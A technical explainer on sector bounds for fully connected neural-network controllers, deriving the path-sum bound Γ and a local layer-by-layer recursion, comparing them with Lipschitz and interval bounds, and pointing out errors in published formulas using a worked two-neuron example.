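# Sector bounds for fully connected neural networks: how they relate input to output and how they differ from Lipschitz and interval bounds

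## What does a sector bound on a neural network say?

A sector bound on a neural network is a pair of linear functions of the input between which the network's output always lies. Like other bounds on neural networks, it guarantees something about the output without requiring a test of every input. Testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because even a network with only two inputs accepts infinitely many pairs of numbers, and an untested pair could produce a harmful output. Guarantees matter most when a network controls a physical system, such as an aircraft or a launch vehicle. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) points out that random simulation can probe such a controller but gives no formal guarantee.

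Both linear functions in a sector bound are zero at zero, so the bound limits the output to a narrow range when the input is small and requires it to be zero when the input is zero.

### The network and its one nonlinear part

The networks in question are fully connected feedforward networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. An input vector z passes through n hidden layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, the biases. It then applies a fixed scalar function φ, the activation function, to every entry of the result separately:

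x₀ = z

vₖ = Wₖ xₖ₋₁ + bₖ, for k = 1, …, n

xₖ = φ(vₖ), for k = 1, …, n

f(z) = Wₙ₊₁ xₙ + bₙ₊₁

The entries of vₖ are the pre-activations, and f(z) is the output. The last line has no activation function, so the output can take either sign even when φ cannot. Control engineers commonly use these equations. *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (Montazeri Hedesh and Siami, 2024) and *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction-Diffusion PDEs* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2026) both start from them. The network in the second paper controls a diffusion process from one end of its domain.

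The only nonlinear part of the network is φ. Without it, the network would reduce to one matrix and one constant vector, and a bound would be unnecessary. We therefore start with φ alone.

### One input: two lines through the origin

A scalar function φ lies in the sector [a, b] if its graph stays between two lines through the origin, one with slope a and one with slope b:

a ≤ φ(v)/v ≤ b, for every v ≠ 0.

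Yin and colleagues instead write the condition as a product, (φ(v) − a·v)·(b·v − φ(v)) ≥ 0. This form needs no division, so it also covers v = 0, where the left side becomes −φ(0)² and the condition therefore requires φ(0) = 0. For negative v, the line with the larger slope is the lower of the two, but the condition still holds as long as the graph lies between them.

For ReLU, the function max(0, v), the ratio of output to input is 0 for every negative v and 1 for every positive v, so its smallest sector is [0, 1]. The hyperbolic tangent has the same smallest sector. Its ratio stays between 0 and 1 because tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is never larger in magnitude. The ratio approaches 1 near the origin and falls toward 0 as v grows in magnitude; it is about 0.76 at v = 1, 0.33 at v = 3 and 0.10 at v = 10. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative v has the narrower sector [0.1, 1].

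No finite a and b give a sector that contains the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), because it equals 0.5 at v = 0. The ratio φ(v)/v is therefore about 50 at v = 0.01 and about 500 at v = 0.001, and it tends to minus infinity as v approaches zero from the left. Yin and colleagues also define an offset sector, whose two lines cross at a chosen point of the graph rather than at the origin. Around the point (0, 0.5), the sigmoid lies in the offset sector [0, 0.25], because subtracting 0.5 leaves ½·tanh(v/2). The 0.5 still enters the next layer as a constant, where it acts like a bias.

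A function must pass through the origin to have a finite sector bound, but this is not sufficient. The square root of v is 0 at v = 0, but its ratio to v is 1/√v, which grows without limit as v approaches 0.

The sector is much older than its use on neural networks. In 1944 A. I. Lurie and V. N. Postnikov analysed systems that are linear except for a single scalar function φ in the feedback path, with φ(0) = 0. In 1949 M. A. Aizerman asked whether such a system is stable whenever φ stays inside the sector of slopes for which a linear feedback would be stable. *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2020) traces both steps back to work on the governors of steam engines. Sectors appeal to engineers because the exact curve of a valve or a damper is often uncertain, and it is much easier to be confident about two slopes that enclose it.

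### Many inputs and outputs

Yin and colleagues put a sector around each activation function, and Biazetto and colleagues still used this approach in 2026. For a network with a thousand neurons, this gives a thousand inequalities, which one has to combine with the weights to learn anything about the output. The alternative is to relate the whole network's output directly to its input, which requires a definition of a sector for functions of several variables.

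Drummond, Guiver and Turner, in *Aizerman Conjectures for a class of multivariate positive systems*, give one that replaces the two slopes with two matrices Σ1 ≤ Σ2:

Σ1 z ≤ f(z) ≤ Σ2 z, for every z with nonnegative entries.

All inequalities hold entry by entry. For a network with p inputs and m outputs, both matrices have m rows and p columns. Each row of Σ1 gives the lower limit for one output, and the same row of Σ2 gives its upper limit, so a sector for m outputs consists of m separate sectors. A sector for a network with two inputs and one output has four numbers, however many neurons the network has. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami adopted this definition in 2024 and seem to have been the first to derive such a pair of matrices for an entire network from its weights and the sector of its activation function.

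The sector bound is restricted to nonnegative inputs because only a linear f could satisfy it for all real inputs. The gap between the upper and lower limits is (Σ2 − Σ1)z. Since Σ2 − Σ1 has no negative entries, the gap is nonnegative when z is nonnegative, but a negative entry in z can put the upper limit below the lower one. If the inequality held for all real inputs, it would hold for both z and −z. The first gives (Σ2 − Σ1)z ≥ 0 and the second gives (Σ2 − Σ1)z ≤ 0, so the gap would be zero for every z. The two matrices would then be equal, and f would be linear.

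With a single input and a single output, the definition by Drummond and colleagues covers only the right half of the scalar sector, where v > 0. ReLU is the identity on that half, so its sector shrinks from [0, 1] to [1, 1]. The two-sided sector [0, 1] is still needed for ReLU inside a network, because negative weights can make pre-activations negative even when all the network's inputs are nonnegative.

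Drummond and colleagues cite a condition by M. I. Gil' that covers inputs of either sign: −Q|z| ≤ f(z) ≤ Q|z|, where Q is a nonnegative matrix and the absolute value is taken entry by entry. These bounds are symmetric about zero, so they allow positive outputs even for a function that produces only negative ones. In many applications, though, inputs are naturally nonnegative. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami mention economics and biology, where quantities such as stocks or populations cannot fall below zero.

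The componentwise definition also forces f(0) = 0, as in the scalar case, because both limits are zero at z = 0. A network with arbitrary biases will usually violate this. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami set every bias to zero, which is enough when φ(0) = 0, as with ReLU and tanh. Biazetto and colleagues keep the hidden-layer biases and choose the output-layer bias to cancel what the rest of the network produces at zero. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) also allows inputs and outputs to be measured from the system's operating point instead of from zero. In control the condition is not very restrictive, since it only means that the controller does nothing when the system is already at rest at the desired operating point.

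A sector bound is global if it holds for every nonnegative input. A local sector bound holds only for inputs in a stated bounded set, and it can be narrower because it covers fewer inputs. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) defines the local version for any closed, bounded and connected set, without restricting the signs of the inputs. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because if the set contains a small ball around the origin, it contains both z and −z for every z in the ball, and by the argument above f must be linear on that ball. The paper's derivation avoids this problem by assuming nonnegative inputs.

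### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The first weight matrix is W1 = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and the second is W2 = [1, −1]. The pre-activations are z1 − z2 and z1 + z2, and the output is

f(z) = max(0, z1 − z2) − max(0, z1 + z2).

For nonnegative inputs the second neuron is always active, so its term is z1 + z2. The first neuron is active only when z1 exceeds z2. If z1 ≥ z2, the output is (z1 − z2) − (z1 + z2) = −2·z2. Otherwise the first term is zero and the output is −z1 − z2. In both cases, f(z) = −z2 − min(z1, z2).

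An upper row for this network is a pair [p, q] with f(z) ≤ p·z1 + q·z2 for all nonnegative z. The row [0, −1] qualifies because min(z1, z2) is never negative, so f(z) ≤ −z2. No valid upper row is smaller in either entry, because the input (1, 0) gives the output 0, which forces p ≥ 0, and the input (0, 1) gives −1, which forces q ≥ −1.

The lower side is less tidy. Three inputs restrict a lower row [p, q]:

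- (1, 0) gives 0, so p ≤ 0;
- (0, 1) gives −1, so q ≤ −1;
- (1, 1) gives −2, so p + q ≤ −2.

These conditions are also sufficient. The diagonal z1 = z2 divides the nonnegative quadrant into two wedges, and f is linear on each. Each of the three inputs lies on a different one of the three edges, and a linear inequality that holds on both edges of a wedge holds everywhere inside it.

The rows [−1, −1] and [0, −2] both meet all three conditions, and raising any entry of either row would break one of them. Neither row is at least as large as the other in both entries. Taking the larger of each pair of entries gives [0, −1], which is not valid. Its entries sum to −1, so at the input (1, 1) it sets the lower limit at −1 when the output is −2. Taking the smaller entries gives [−1, −2], which is valid but worse than both original rows.

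| Input (z1, z2) | Output f(z) | Upper limit, row [0, −1] | Lower limit, row [−1, −1] | Lower limit, row [0, −2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| (1, 3) | −4 | −3 | −4 | −6 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (0.03, 0.01) | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The tightest sector therefore need not be unique. This network has infinitely many, since no row on the segment between the two, such as [−0.5, −1.5], can be improved. On nonnegative inputs f is the larger of two linear functions, −2·z2 and −z1 − z2, so each is a lower bound. Using both would reproduce f exactly, but a sector allows only one lower row per output. Reversing the sign of W2 would give a single best lower row and a segment of upper rows that cannot be improved.

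The better lower row depends on the inputs and on the purpose. The gap between the upper and lower limits is z1 with [−1, −1] and z2 with [0, −2], so the first row is better wherever z1 is the smaller input. In a stability proof the individual entries also matter, and a proof can succeed with one row and fail with the other. "The sector of this network" is therefore a loose phrase, since a network can have more than one. Drummond and colleagues note that lowering Σ1 or raising Σ2 always gives a larger sector that contains the old one. This ranks some pairs of sectors but not all, and it does not rank the two here.

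The example also shows that the lower limit can fail outside the nonnegative quadrant. At z = (−1, 0), both neurons output 0, so the network's output is 0, but the row [−1, −1] gives a lower limit of 1. At z = (0, −1), the network's output is 1, but the row [0, −2] gives a lower limit of 2.

### Two older bounds

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami derived their sector bound because existing bounds on neural networks, two of which they name, did not have the form their stability proof required.

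A Lipschitz constant of a network f is a number L such that ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L·‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. Its value depends on the choice of norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use the Euclidean norm unless they state another.

Interval bound propagation starts with a box, which is a lower and an upper limit for each input, and computes a box for the values in each layer in turn. The last box contains every output the network can produce from inputs within those limits. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) credits the method to two 2018 papers, one by Gowal and colleagues and one by Mirman and colleagues.

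## How is a sector bound computed from the weights and the activation functions?

The global sector bound of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami needs only the absolute values of the weights and one number for the activation function. If φ lies in the sector [a₁, a₂], that number is c = max(|a₁|, |a₂|), so c = 1 for ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh. For a network with n hidden layers and no biases, they define

Γ = cⁿ · |Wₙ₊₁| · |Wₙ| ⋯ |W₁|

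where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Their theorem states that −Γz ≤ f(z) ≤ Γz for every z with nonnegative entries. In terms of the definition by Drummond and colleagues, Σ1 = −Γ and Σ2 = Γ. The exponent of c is n, although there are n + 1 weight matrices, because the output layer has no activation function.

### The proof, one layer at a time

For a single neuron, the sector condition implies |φ(v)| ≤ c·|v|.

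The first layer computes x₁ = φ(W₁z), and applying this inequality to every entry gives |x₁| ≤ c·|W₁z|. Each entry of W₁z is a sum of weights times inputs. By the triangle inequality, the magnitude of a sum is at most the sum of the magnitudes, so |W₁z| ≤ |W₁|·|z| and

|x₁| ≤ c·|W₁|·|z|.

The same two steps for the second layer give |x₂| ≤ c·|W₂|·|x₁|. We can now put the limit for |x₁| in place of |x₁| itself. Since |W₂| has no negative entries, a larger vector on its right can only make the product larger, and so

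|x₂| ≤ c²·|W₂|·|W₁|·|z|.

Each further hidden layer multiplies the bound by c and by the matrix of absolute values of its weights. The output layer multiplies it only by such a matrix, and the result is |f(z)| ≤ Γ|z|.

This argument does not depend on the signs of the inputs, so |f(z)| ≤ Γ|z| holds for every real z. This is the condition by Gil' from the previous section, with Q = Γ. Nonnegative inputs are needed only in the last step, where |z| = z makes Γ|z| linear in z. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami write z instead of |z| from the first line, so their theorem is narrower than what the argument proves.

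The derivation requires zero biases at every layer. With a bias, the first step would be |W₁z + b₁| ≤ |W₁|·|z| + |b₁|, and the |b₁| term does not shrink as z does. The activation functions can differ between layers. If layer k has its own constant cₖ, the product of these constants replaces cⁿ.

### Each entry is a sum over paths

Each path from input j to output i passes through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its value is the absolute value of the product of the weights along it. The entry of Γ in row i and column j is cⁿ times the sum of these values over all such paths. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) write out this sum for the same matrix product and use the product's norm as a Lipschitz bound.

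The two-neuron network from the previous section, with W1 = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and W2 = [1, −1], has four paths:

| Path | Product of weights | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| z1, first neuron, output | 1 · 1 = 1 | 1 |
| z1, second neuron, output | 1 · (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| z2, first neuron, output | (−1) · 1 = −1 | 1 |
| z2, second neuron, output | 1 · (−1) = −1 | 1 |

Two paths start at each input, so Γ = [2, 2].

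Machine learning researchers studied path sums before anyone used them as sectors. They wanted a measure of a network's complexity that would predict how well its accuracy on training data carries over to new data. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) studied regularization by paths, and *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (2018) measured complexity through a product of matrices. In *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019) add up all entries of |Wₙ₊₁| ⋯ |W₁| and call the total the 1-path variation. For a network with one output, it equals the older 1-path norm. When c = 1, Γ is therefore the matrix product itself, with a separate entry for each pair of input and output. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami added the use of Γ as a sector in a stability proof.

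Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, compute the path norm of a ReLU network in one forward pass by replacing each weight with its absolute value and setting every input to 1. Using z as the input to the same modified network gives Γz without forming Γ.

The bound can be computed quickly because the calculation doesn't require listing every path. A network with two inputs, hidden layers of 10, 15 and 15 neurons and one output has 2,250 paths from each input, but multiplying the matrices from the output side takes about 400 multiplications, roughly one per weight. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami report 0.000026 seconds for this network and 0.000025 seconds for one with two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The times are nearly equal even though the larger network has about three times as many weights, so most of the measured time is probably fixed overhead.

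### What the absolute values leave out

The output of the two-neuron network is never positive when its inputs are nonnegative, but the sector ±[2, 2] allows outputs up to 2·z1 + 2·z2. At the input (1, 1), the output is −2, and this sector allows anything from −4 to 4. The tight sectors from the previous section allow only −2 to −1, an eighth of that width.

The formula's sector is wider than the exact one partly because the formula ignores the signs of the weights. For example, a linear network with weight −1 computes f(z) = −z. Its exact sector is [−1, −1], but the formula gives [−1, 1], the same as for f(z) = z. The same problem arises for any controller whose output always has the same sign as its input, or always the opposite sign.

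Symmetry explains only part of why Γ is loose. The row [1, 1] gives a valid symmetric bound for the two-neuron network, even when inputs can have either sign. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and |z1| + |z2|, and the network subtracts one from the other, so |f(z)| ≤ |z1| + |z2|. Γ is twice as large because computing it adds the magnitudes of paths that have opposite signs. The two paths from z1 contribute +1 and −1, which cancel when both neurons are active, and only one path remains when a single neuron is active. The slope with respect to z1 can therefore be 0, 1 or −1, but not 2.

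The formula also leaves out the smaller of the two activation slopes. The sectors of the identity, leaky ReLU and ReLU differ only in this slope, so all three receive the same Γ. The lower limit can be loose as a result. In a ReLU network whose weights are all nonnegative, nonnegative inputs give nonnegative pre-activations, so ReLU changes nothing and f(z) = Γz exactly. The upper limit then equals the output, while the lower limit, −Γz, is 2Γz below it.

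Γ is the smallest bound that can be computed from |W| and c alone. A network with the weights |W| and the activation function φ(v) = c·v has the output Γz, and reversing the sign of its last weight matrix changes the output to −Γz. Both networks have the same absolute weights and the same c, so a bound computed only from these must include both outputs. A tighter bound has to use the signs of the weights or the second slope. The local bound by Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues keeps the signs by splitting each weight matrix into a positive and a negative part.

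Some of the gap between the output and the upper limit comes from using one sector for all inputs, not from the formula for Γ. For example, the one-neuron network f(z) = 0.01·tanh(100·z) never exceeds 0.01, but Γ = 1, so at z = 1 the upper limit is a hundred times the output. No smaller Γ would be valid, because the slope of f at zero is exactly 1. A global sector has to cover the steep part near the origin, which makes it loose at larger inputs.

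### How much cancellation do real networks have?

Taking absolute values before multiplying the weights does not loosen the bound when all paths between the same input and output have products of the same sign. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves this condition for linear networks with two weight matrices and shows that it is restrictive. If such a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the product can be chosen freely, which is 19 of 100 for d = 10. Nonnegative weights always satisfy the condition. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) similarly shows that, under certain positivity assumptions and for standard choices of norms, a network has the same Lipschitz constant as the linear network with the same weights.

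Random weights are far from this case. Mao and colleagues compare the expected size of an entry of |W₂W₁|, which accounts for cancellation between paths, with that of an entry of |W₂|·|W₁|, which ignores it. For independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, the ratio of the first to the second is proportional to one over the square root of the hidden layer's width. At a width of 500 it is 0.056, so the path sum is about 18 times too large for a linear network. For a two-layer ReLU network, the overestimate is smaller by a factor that approaches √2 at large widths, because inactive neurons leave fewer paths to cancel.

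Pintore and Després tested small ReLU networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. They drew 1,000 sets of random weights and tried every combination of active and inactive neurons, which is feasible only for networks this small. On average, the largest row sum of Γ was about 3.8 times the largest row sum of absolute slopes.

Training can make the problem much worse or almost remove it. Mao and colleagues measured the slopes of image classifiers around individual images and divided them by the path sum over the neurons active there. The ratio was 0.001 for a network trained on images altered to mislead it, and 0.80 for a network with the same architecture trained to keep its interval bounds narrow under alterations of the same size. The second network was less accurate, at 63.0 percent against 81.2 percent. Γ also includes the inactive paths, so it can only be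 a looser bound on these local slopes. These are convolutional networks with thousands of inputs, and a small controller may not behave the same way, but the result suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a tight Γ.

### The published bounds for trained controllers

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami report Γ for two tanh networks with two inputs and one output:

| Neurons per layer | Sector | Paths from each input |
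|---|---|---|
| 10/10/1 | ±[2.65, 1.61] | 100 |
| 10/15/15/1 | ±[2.75, 1.47] | 2,250 |

They plot the outputs at 100 random inputs, all of which lie inside the sector, as the theorem guarantees. They describe the bound as quite precise for one network and conservative for another.

The bound for the second network can be checked more exactly because the network was trained to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator. This is a linear feedback rule that minimizes a weighted cost of deviations and control effort, and it can be computed from the system and the cost's weights. For the values in the paper, the rule is approximately u = −0.106·z1 − 0.129·z2. If the network imitates it closely, its output has slopes near these two coefficients, while the sector allows slopes of up to ±2.75 and ±1.47. The bound is then about 26 times too large for the first input and 11 times too large for the second.

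The paper also contains a discrepancy. The matrix and eigenvalues printed in its stability calculation for this network match Γ ≈ [0.83, 1.19], not [2.75, 1.47]. The system passes the stability test with either row, so the example's conclusion still holds, but it is unclear which row belongs to the trained network. Even the smaller row is eight to nine times the regulator's slopes.

A third network, from *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues, 2025), has a single input and imitates a controller that multiplies its input by a constant. The formula gives a sector with slopes of ±0.91. In a plot of the network's output at random positive inputs against progressively narrower sectors, the output left the sector at a slope of about 0.25. This suggests that the formula's bound is up to 3.6 times too large, although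 sampled inputs cannot prove that any of the narrower sectors is valid.

### Growth with depth and width

If every weight has magnitude w and each of the n hidden layers has d neurons, then each entry of Γ is cⁿ·dⁿ·wⁿ⁺¹, since there are dⁿ paths with n + 1 weights each. Adding a layer multiplies the bound by c·d·w, so the bound grows exponentially with depth if c·d·w is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

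This explains how the deeper of the two published networks could have almost the same sector as the shallower one. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami take the similarity as a sign that one can train a network with an extra layer without widening the sector much. That is possible, but only with smaller weights. If all weights were equal in magnitude, the first entry of Γ would require weights of about 0.30 in the 10/10/1 network and 0.19 in the 10/15/15/1 network. Two separately trained networks do not establish that training usually makes the weights smaller in deeper networks, and Montazeri Hedesh and Siami expect more layers to widen the sector in general.

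The bound can also grow while the function stays the same. For example, eight successive rotations of the plane by 45 degrees, written as a linear network with eight weight matrices, make a full turn, so the output equals the input. Every entry of each rotation matrix has magnitude 1/√2, and multiplying the eight matrices of absolute values gives a Γ whose four entries are all 8. The first output is z1, but its sector is ±(8·z1 + 8·z2). *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves exponential growth of this kind for layer-by-layer interval bounds in linear networks with orthogonal weight matrices, such as rotations. The widths of those intervals come from the same product of absolute values.

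Pintore and Després give an example in which the choice of weights alone decides how fast the bound grows. Their building block is a hat function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, always with slope 2 or −2. Two ReLU neurons can represent it in more than one way:

1 − max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2x)

max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

The path sum is 4 for the first version and 6 for the second. It leaves out the biases but still limits the slope. Applying the hat function r times gives a steepest slope of 2ʳ, with path sums of 4ʳ and 6ʳ. Pintore and Després then approximate x² by starting with x and subtracting, for each r, the hat function applied r times and divided by 4ʳ. With the first version, each term adds 1 to the bound, which reaches 7 at six hidden layers, while the true maximum slope is 1.98. With the second version, the r-th term adds 1.5ʳ, so the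 bound grows exponentially even though both networks compute the same function.

The path sum is too large to be of any practical use for modern image classifiers. Gonon and colleagues computed the path norm of ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and obtained 1.3 × 10³⁰, including paths that start at biases. This is an average of nearly 10²² for each of the network's roughly 150 million input-output pairs. For the deeper versions, with 34 to 152 layers, the sum exceeded the 32-bit floating-point maximum.

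Removing weights lowers the path norm, because a weight of zero eliminates every path through it. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of ResNet18 and retrained the rest. After 19 rounds, the path norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, the network was more accurate than the original.

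## How much tighter does the bound become when the inputs are limited?

The matrix Γ has to cover every nonnegative input, so it uses the steepest slope that the activation function has anywhere. If the inputs stay within a known range, the pre-activations do too, and a narrower sector may be enough. For v between 0.5 and 2, the ratio tanh(v)/v falls from 0.924 at the lower end to 0.482 at the upper end, so

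0.482·v ≤ tanh(v) ≤ 0.924·v,

whereas the sector for all v is [0, 1].

Yin and colleagues use local sectors because they find the global sector often too coarse for stability analysis. On a range from −r to r, their sector for tanh is [tanh(r)/r, 1]. Like Biazetto and colleagues, they compute a separate sector for each neuron. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) instead carry the slopes from layer to layer and obtain one local sector for the whole network. Montazeri and Siami restated the method later that year and extended it to networks with biases, though the simpler version without biases already contains the main difficulty.

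### The recursion

The method starts from a box of nonnegative inputs, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each entry of z. A first pass through the network uses interval bound propagation to find a range for every pre-activation. A second pass computes two slope matrices for every layer, with one row per neuron and one column per network input, such that

Lₖ z ≤ vₖ ≤ Uₖ z, for every z in the box.

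For the first layer v₁ = W₁z, so L₁ = U₁ = W₁ and the bound is exact.

The activation step turns limits on a neuron's pre-activation v into limits on its output φ(v). It has three cases, depending on the range from the first pass:

- If the range is positive, as with [0.5, 2], tanh(v) lies between 0.482·v and 0.924·v.
- If the range is negative, as with [−2, −0.5], the two slopes change places and tanh(v) lies between 0.924·v and 0.482·v, because the steeper line is the lower one for negative v.
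- If the range crosses zero, tanh(v) lies between −|v| and |v|.

These limits still contain v, which the recursion replaces with its own limits in terms of z. Let ℓ and u be the neuron's rows in Lₖ and Uₖ. In the first two cases, the output lies between β·ℓz and α·uz, where β is the slope of the lower line and α that of the upper line. In the third case it lies between −c·|ℓ|z and c·|u|z, with the same c as in Γ. If a range begins or ends exactly at zero, the ratio φ(v)/v has no value there, and the slope of φ on that side of zero takes its place. Collecting the new rows for all neurons in the layer gives two matrices with

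Pₖ z ≤ xₖ ≤ Qₖ z.

The weight step splits the next weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps only the positive entries, and W⁻, which keeps only the negative ones. A positive weight turns a lower limit into a lower limit, while a negative weight turns an upper limit into a lower limit. Therefore

Lₖ₊₁ = W⁺Pₖ + W⁻Qₖ

Uₖ₊₁ = W⁺Qₖ + W⁻Pₖ.

No activation function follows the last weight matrix, so Lₙ₊₁ and Uₙ₊₁ bound the output itself and are the Σ1 and Σ2 of the local sector. The second pass takes little compute because it multiplies each weight twice per network input, once for L and once for U.

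The proof is by induction over the layers, and every step preserves the inequalities. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for proving properties of neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, uses the same argument for other bounds. If the rule for each operation is sound, the bound on the whole network is too.

Montazeri and Siami assume that φ is monotone on the range and compute both slopes at the range's endpoints, but this assumption is too weak. The activation function SiLU, v/(1 + e^(−v)), increases on [0.5, 2], and so does its ratio to v, from 0.622 to 0.881. The published formula would therefore swap the bounds, making 0.881 the lower slope and 0.622 the upper one. Using the smallest and largest values of φ(v)/v on the range as the slopes avoids this error, and gives the same slopes as the published formula for tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU.

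### The two-neuron network again

Suppose both inputs to the network f(z) = max(0, z1 − z2) − max(0, z1 + z2) range from 0 to 1. The first pre-activation, z1 − z2, then ranges from −1 to 1 and crosses zero, while the second, z1 + z2, ranges from 0 to 2.

The rows for the two pre-activations are [1, −1] and [1, 1]. For the first neuron, the published rule for a crossing gives an output between the rows [−1, −1] and [1, 1]. The second neuron is always active, so both of its rows stay [1, 1]. The output weights are 1 and −1, and the weight step gives

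lower row: [−1, −1] − [1, 1] = [−2, −2]

upper row: [1, 1] − [1, 1] = [0, 0].

This improves on the global sector ±[2, 2], since it rules out positive outputs, but the lower row is the same as before.

All of the remaining looseness comes from the first neuron. Its output, max(0, z1 − z2), is never negative and never exceeds z1, so it lies between the rows [0, 0] and [1, 0]. With these rows, the weight step gives

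lower row: [0, 0] − [1, 1] = [−1, −1]

upper row: [1, 0] − [1, 1] = [0, −1].

Both are among the tightest rows found by hand for this network. At the input (1, 1), where the output is −2, the published rule allows outputs from −4 to 0 and the better one allows −2 to −1.

The same improvement works for any activation function with a sector inside [0, 1]. The function's value lies between min(0, v) and max(0, v), so the lower row needs only the negative entries of ℓ, and the upper row only the positive entries of u. The published rule uses the absolute values of all entries, so its bounds are never tighter. ReLU is never negative, so its lower row can be zero.

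The other tight lower row, [0, −2], comes from a different choice for the first neuron. Since max(0, v) ≥ v, the row [1, −1] is also a valid lower row for its output, and [1, −1] − [1, 1] = [0, −2]. Any line a·v with a between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, and varying a produces the whole segment of lower rows that cannot be improved. Some verification tools choose a for each crossing ReLU by optimisation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that first runs interval bound propagation to find the crossing neurons, then tunes their slopes separately for lower and upper bounds. The other ReLU neurons have fixed slopes.

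### Why crossing neurons cause most of the loss

If a ReLU's pre-activation is always positive or always negative, the ReLU multiplies it by exactly 1 or 0 and adds nothing to the gap between the two rows. A tanh neuron whose pre-activation never changes sign adds to the gap because α and β differ, but it keeps the signs of the weights that lead to it. The published rule for ranges that cross zero replaces ℓ with −|ℓ| and u with |u|, which discards those signs for the rest of the network. Losing the signs also made Γ loose.

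In the worst case, every neuron crosses zero and limiting the inputs does not tighten the bound. The recursion then takes absolute values at every layer and returns exactly ±Γ, the global sector of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami. The local sector is never wider than ±Γ, because no step can make an entry larger in magnitude than the corresponding entry of the absolute-value product.

How often this happens depends strongly on the number of inputs. Suppose the box starts at the origin, as it must to include the resting point of a control system. A first-layer neuron then avoids crossing zero only if all its weights have the same sign. With p inputs and random signs, this has probability 2^(1−p). No first-layer neuron crosses zero with one input, half do with two, and all but about one in 512 do with ten. Training can change these proportions, but a network with many inputs would need very unusual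 weights to avoid most crossings.

The first pass can also report that a pre-activation crosses zero when it never does. Suppose two ReLU neurons both output z, with z between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts half of the second output from the first. Its pre-activation is 0.5·z, which is never negative. Interval bound propagation treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.5 to 1, so the published rule gives the sector ±0.5, although the exact slope is 0.5. The slope matrices already rule out the crossing, since L = U = 0.5. If ℓ has no negative entries, the pre-activation cannot be negative for any nonnegative input, even if the first pass reports a crossing. Checking this before applying the crossing rule takes almost no computation.

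### The product printed in the theorem

Montazeri and Siami do not state their final result as the last step of the recursion. Their theorem gives the lower matrix as a product, which in the notation above is

Lₙ₊₁ · Pₙ ⋯ P₁,

and the upper matrix as the same product with Uₙ₊₁ and the Qₖ. This formula is wrong. Pₖ already describes the whole path from the network's input to layer k, so the product counts the earlier layers more than once.

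The problem is also visible in the dimensions. Lₙ₊₁ has one column per network input, and Pₙ has one row per neuron in the last hidden layer, so they can be multiplied only if these two numbers are equal. They are not equal in a network with one input and ten neurons in its last hidden layer, for example.

In the two-neuron network, the dimensions do match, but the result is false. With the published crossing rule, L₂ = [−2, −2] and P₁ = [[−1, −1], [1, 1]], so the lower product is [0, 0]. The upper product is also [0, 0] because U₂ = [0, 0]. Together they would force the output to be zero everywhere, but f(1, 1) = −2.

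The earlier paper by Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami prints the product with W₁ in place of P₁. For this network, that gives the lower row [−2, −2]·W₁ = [−4, 0]. At the input (0, 1), the lower limit is then 0, but the output is −1.

Neither error affects the recursion, whose last two matrices are the sector without further multiplication. The numbers reported for trained controllers presumably come from the recursion. Those controllers have one input, so the printed product could be evaluated only if every hidden layer had a single neuron.

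### The local sectors of two trained controllers

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami trained a network on data from a PID controller, a standard design that responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. They computed the network's local sector for several input ranges that start at zero. The upper slope rises as the range grows and reaches −1.276 on [0, 12.2]. They stopped there because −1.276 is the largest upper slope that passes their stability test for this plant.

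The bound seems to lose very little at this point, since comparing the network's output directly with the line of slope −1.276 also gave a limit of 12.2. Such close agreement is possible because the recursion is exact for some networks with one input. This happens, for example, when a network has one hidden layer of tanh neurons and each neuron's input and output weights have opposite signs. On the range [0, r], the recursion then gives the narrowest valid sector, with the slope of f at zero as its lower slope and f(r)/r as its upper slope.

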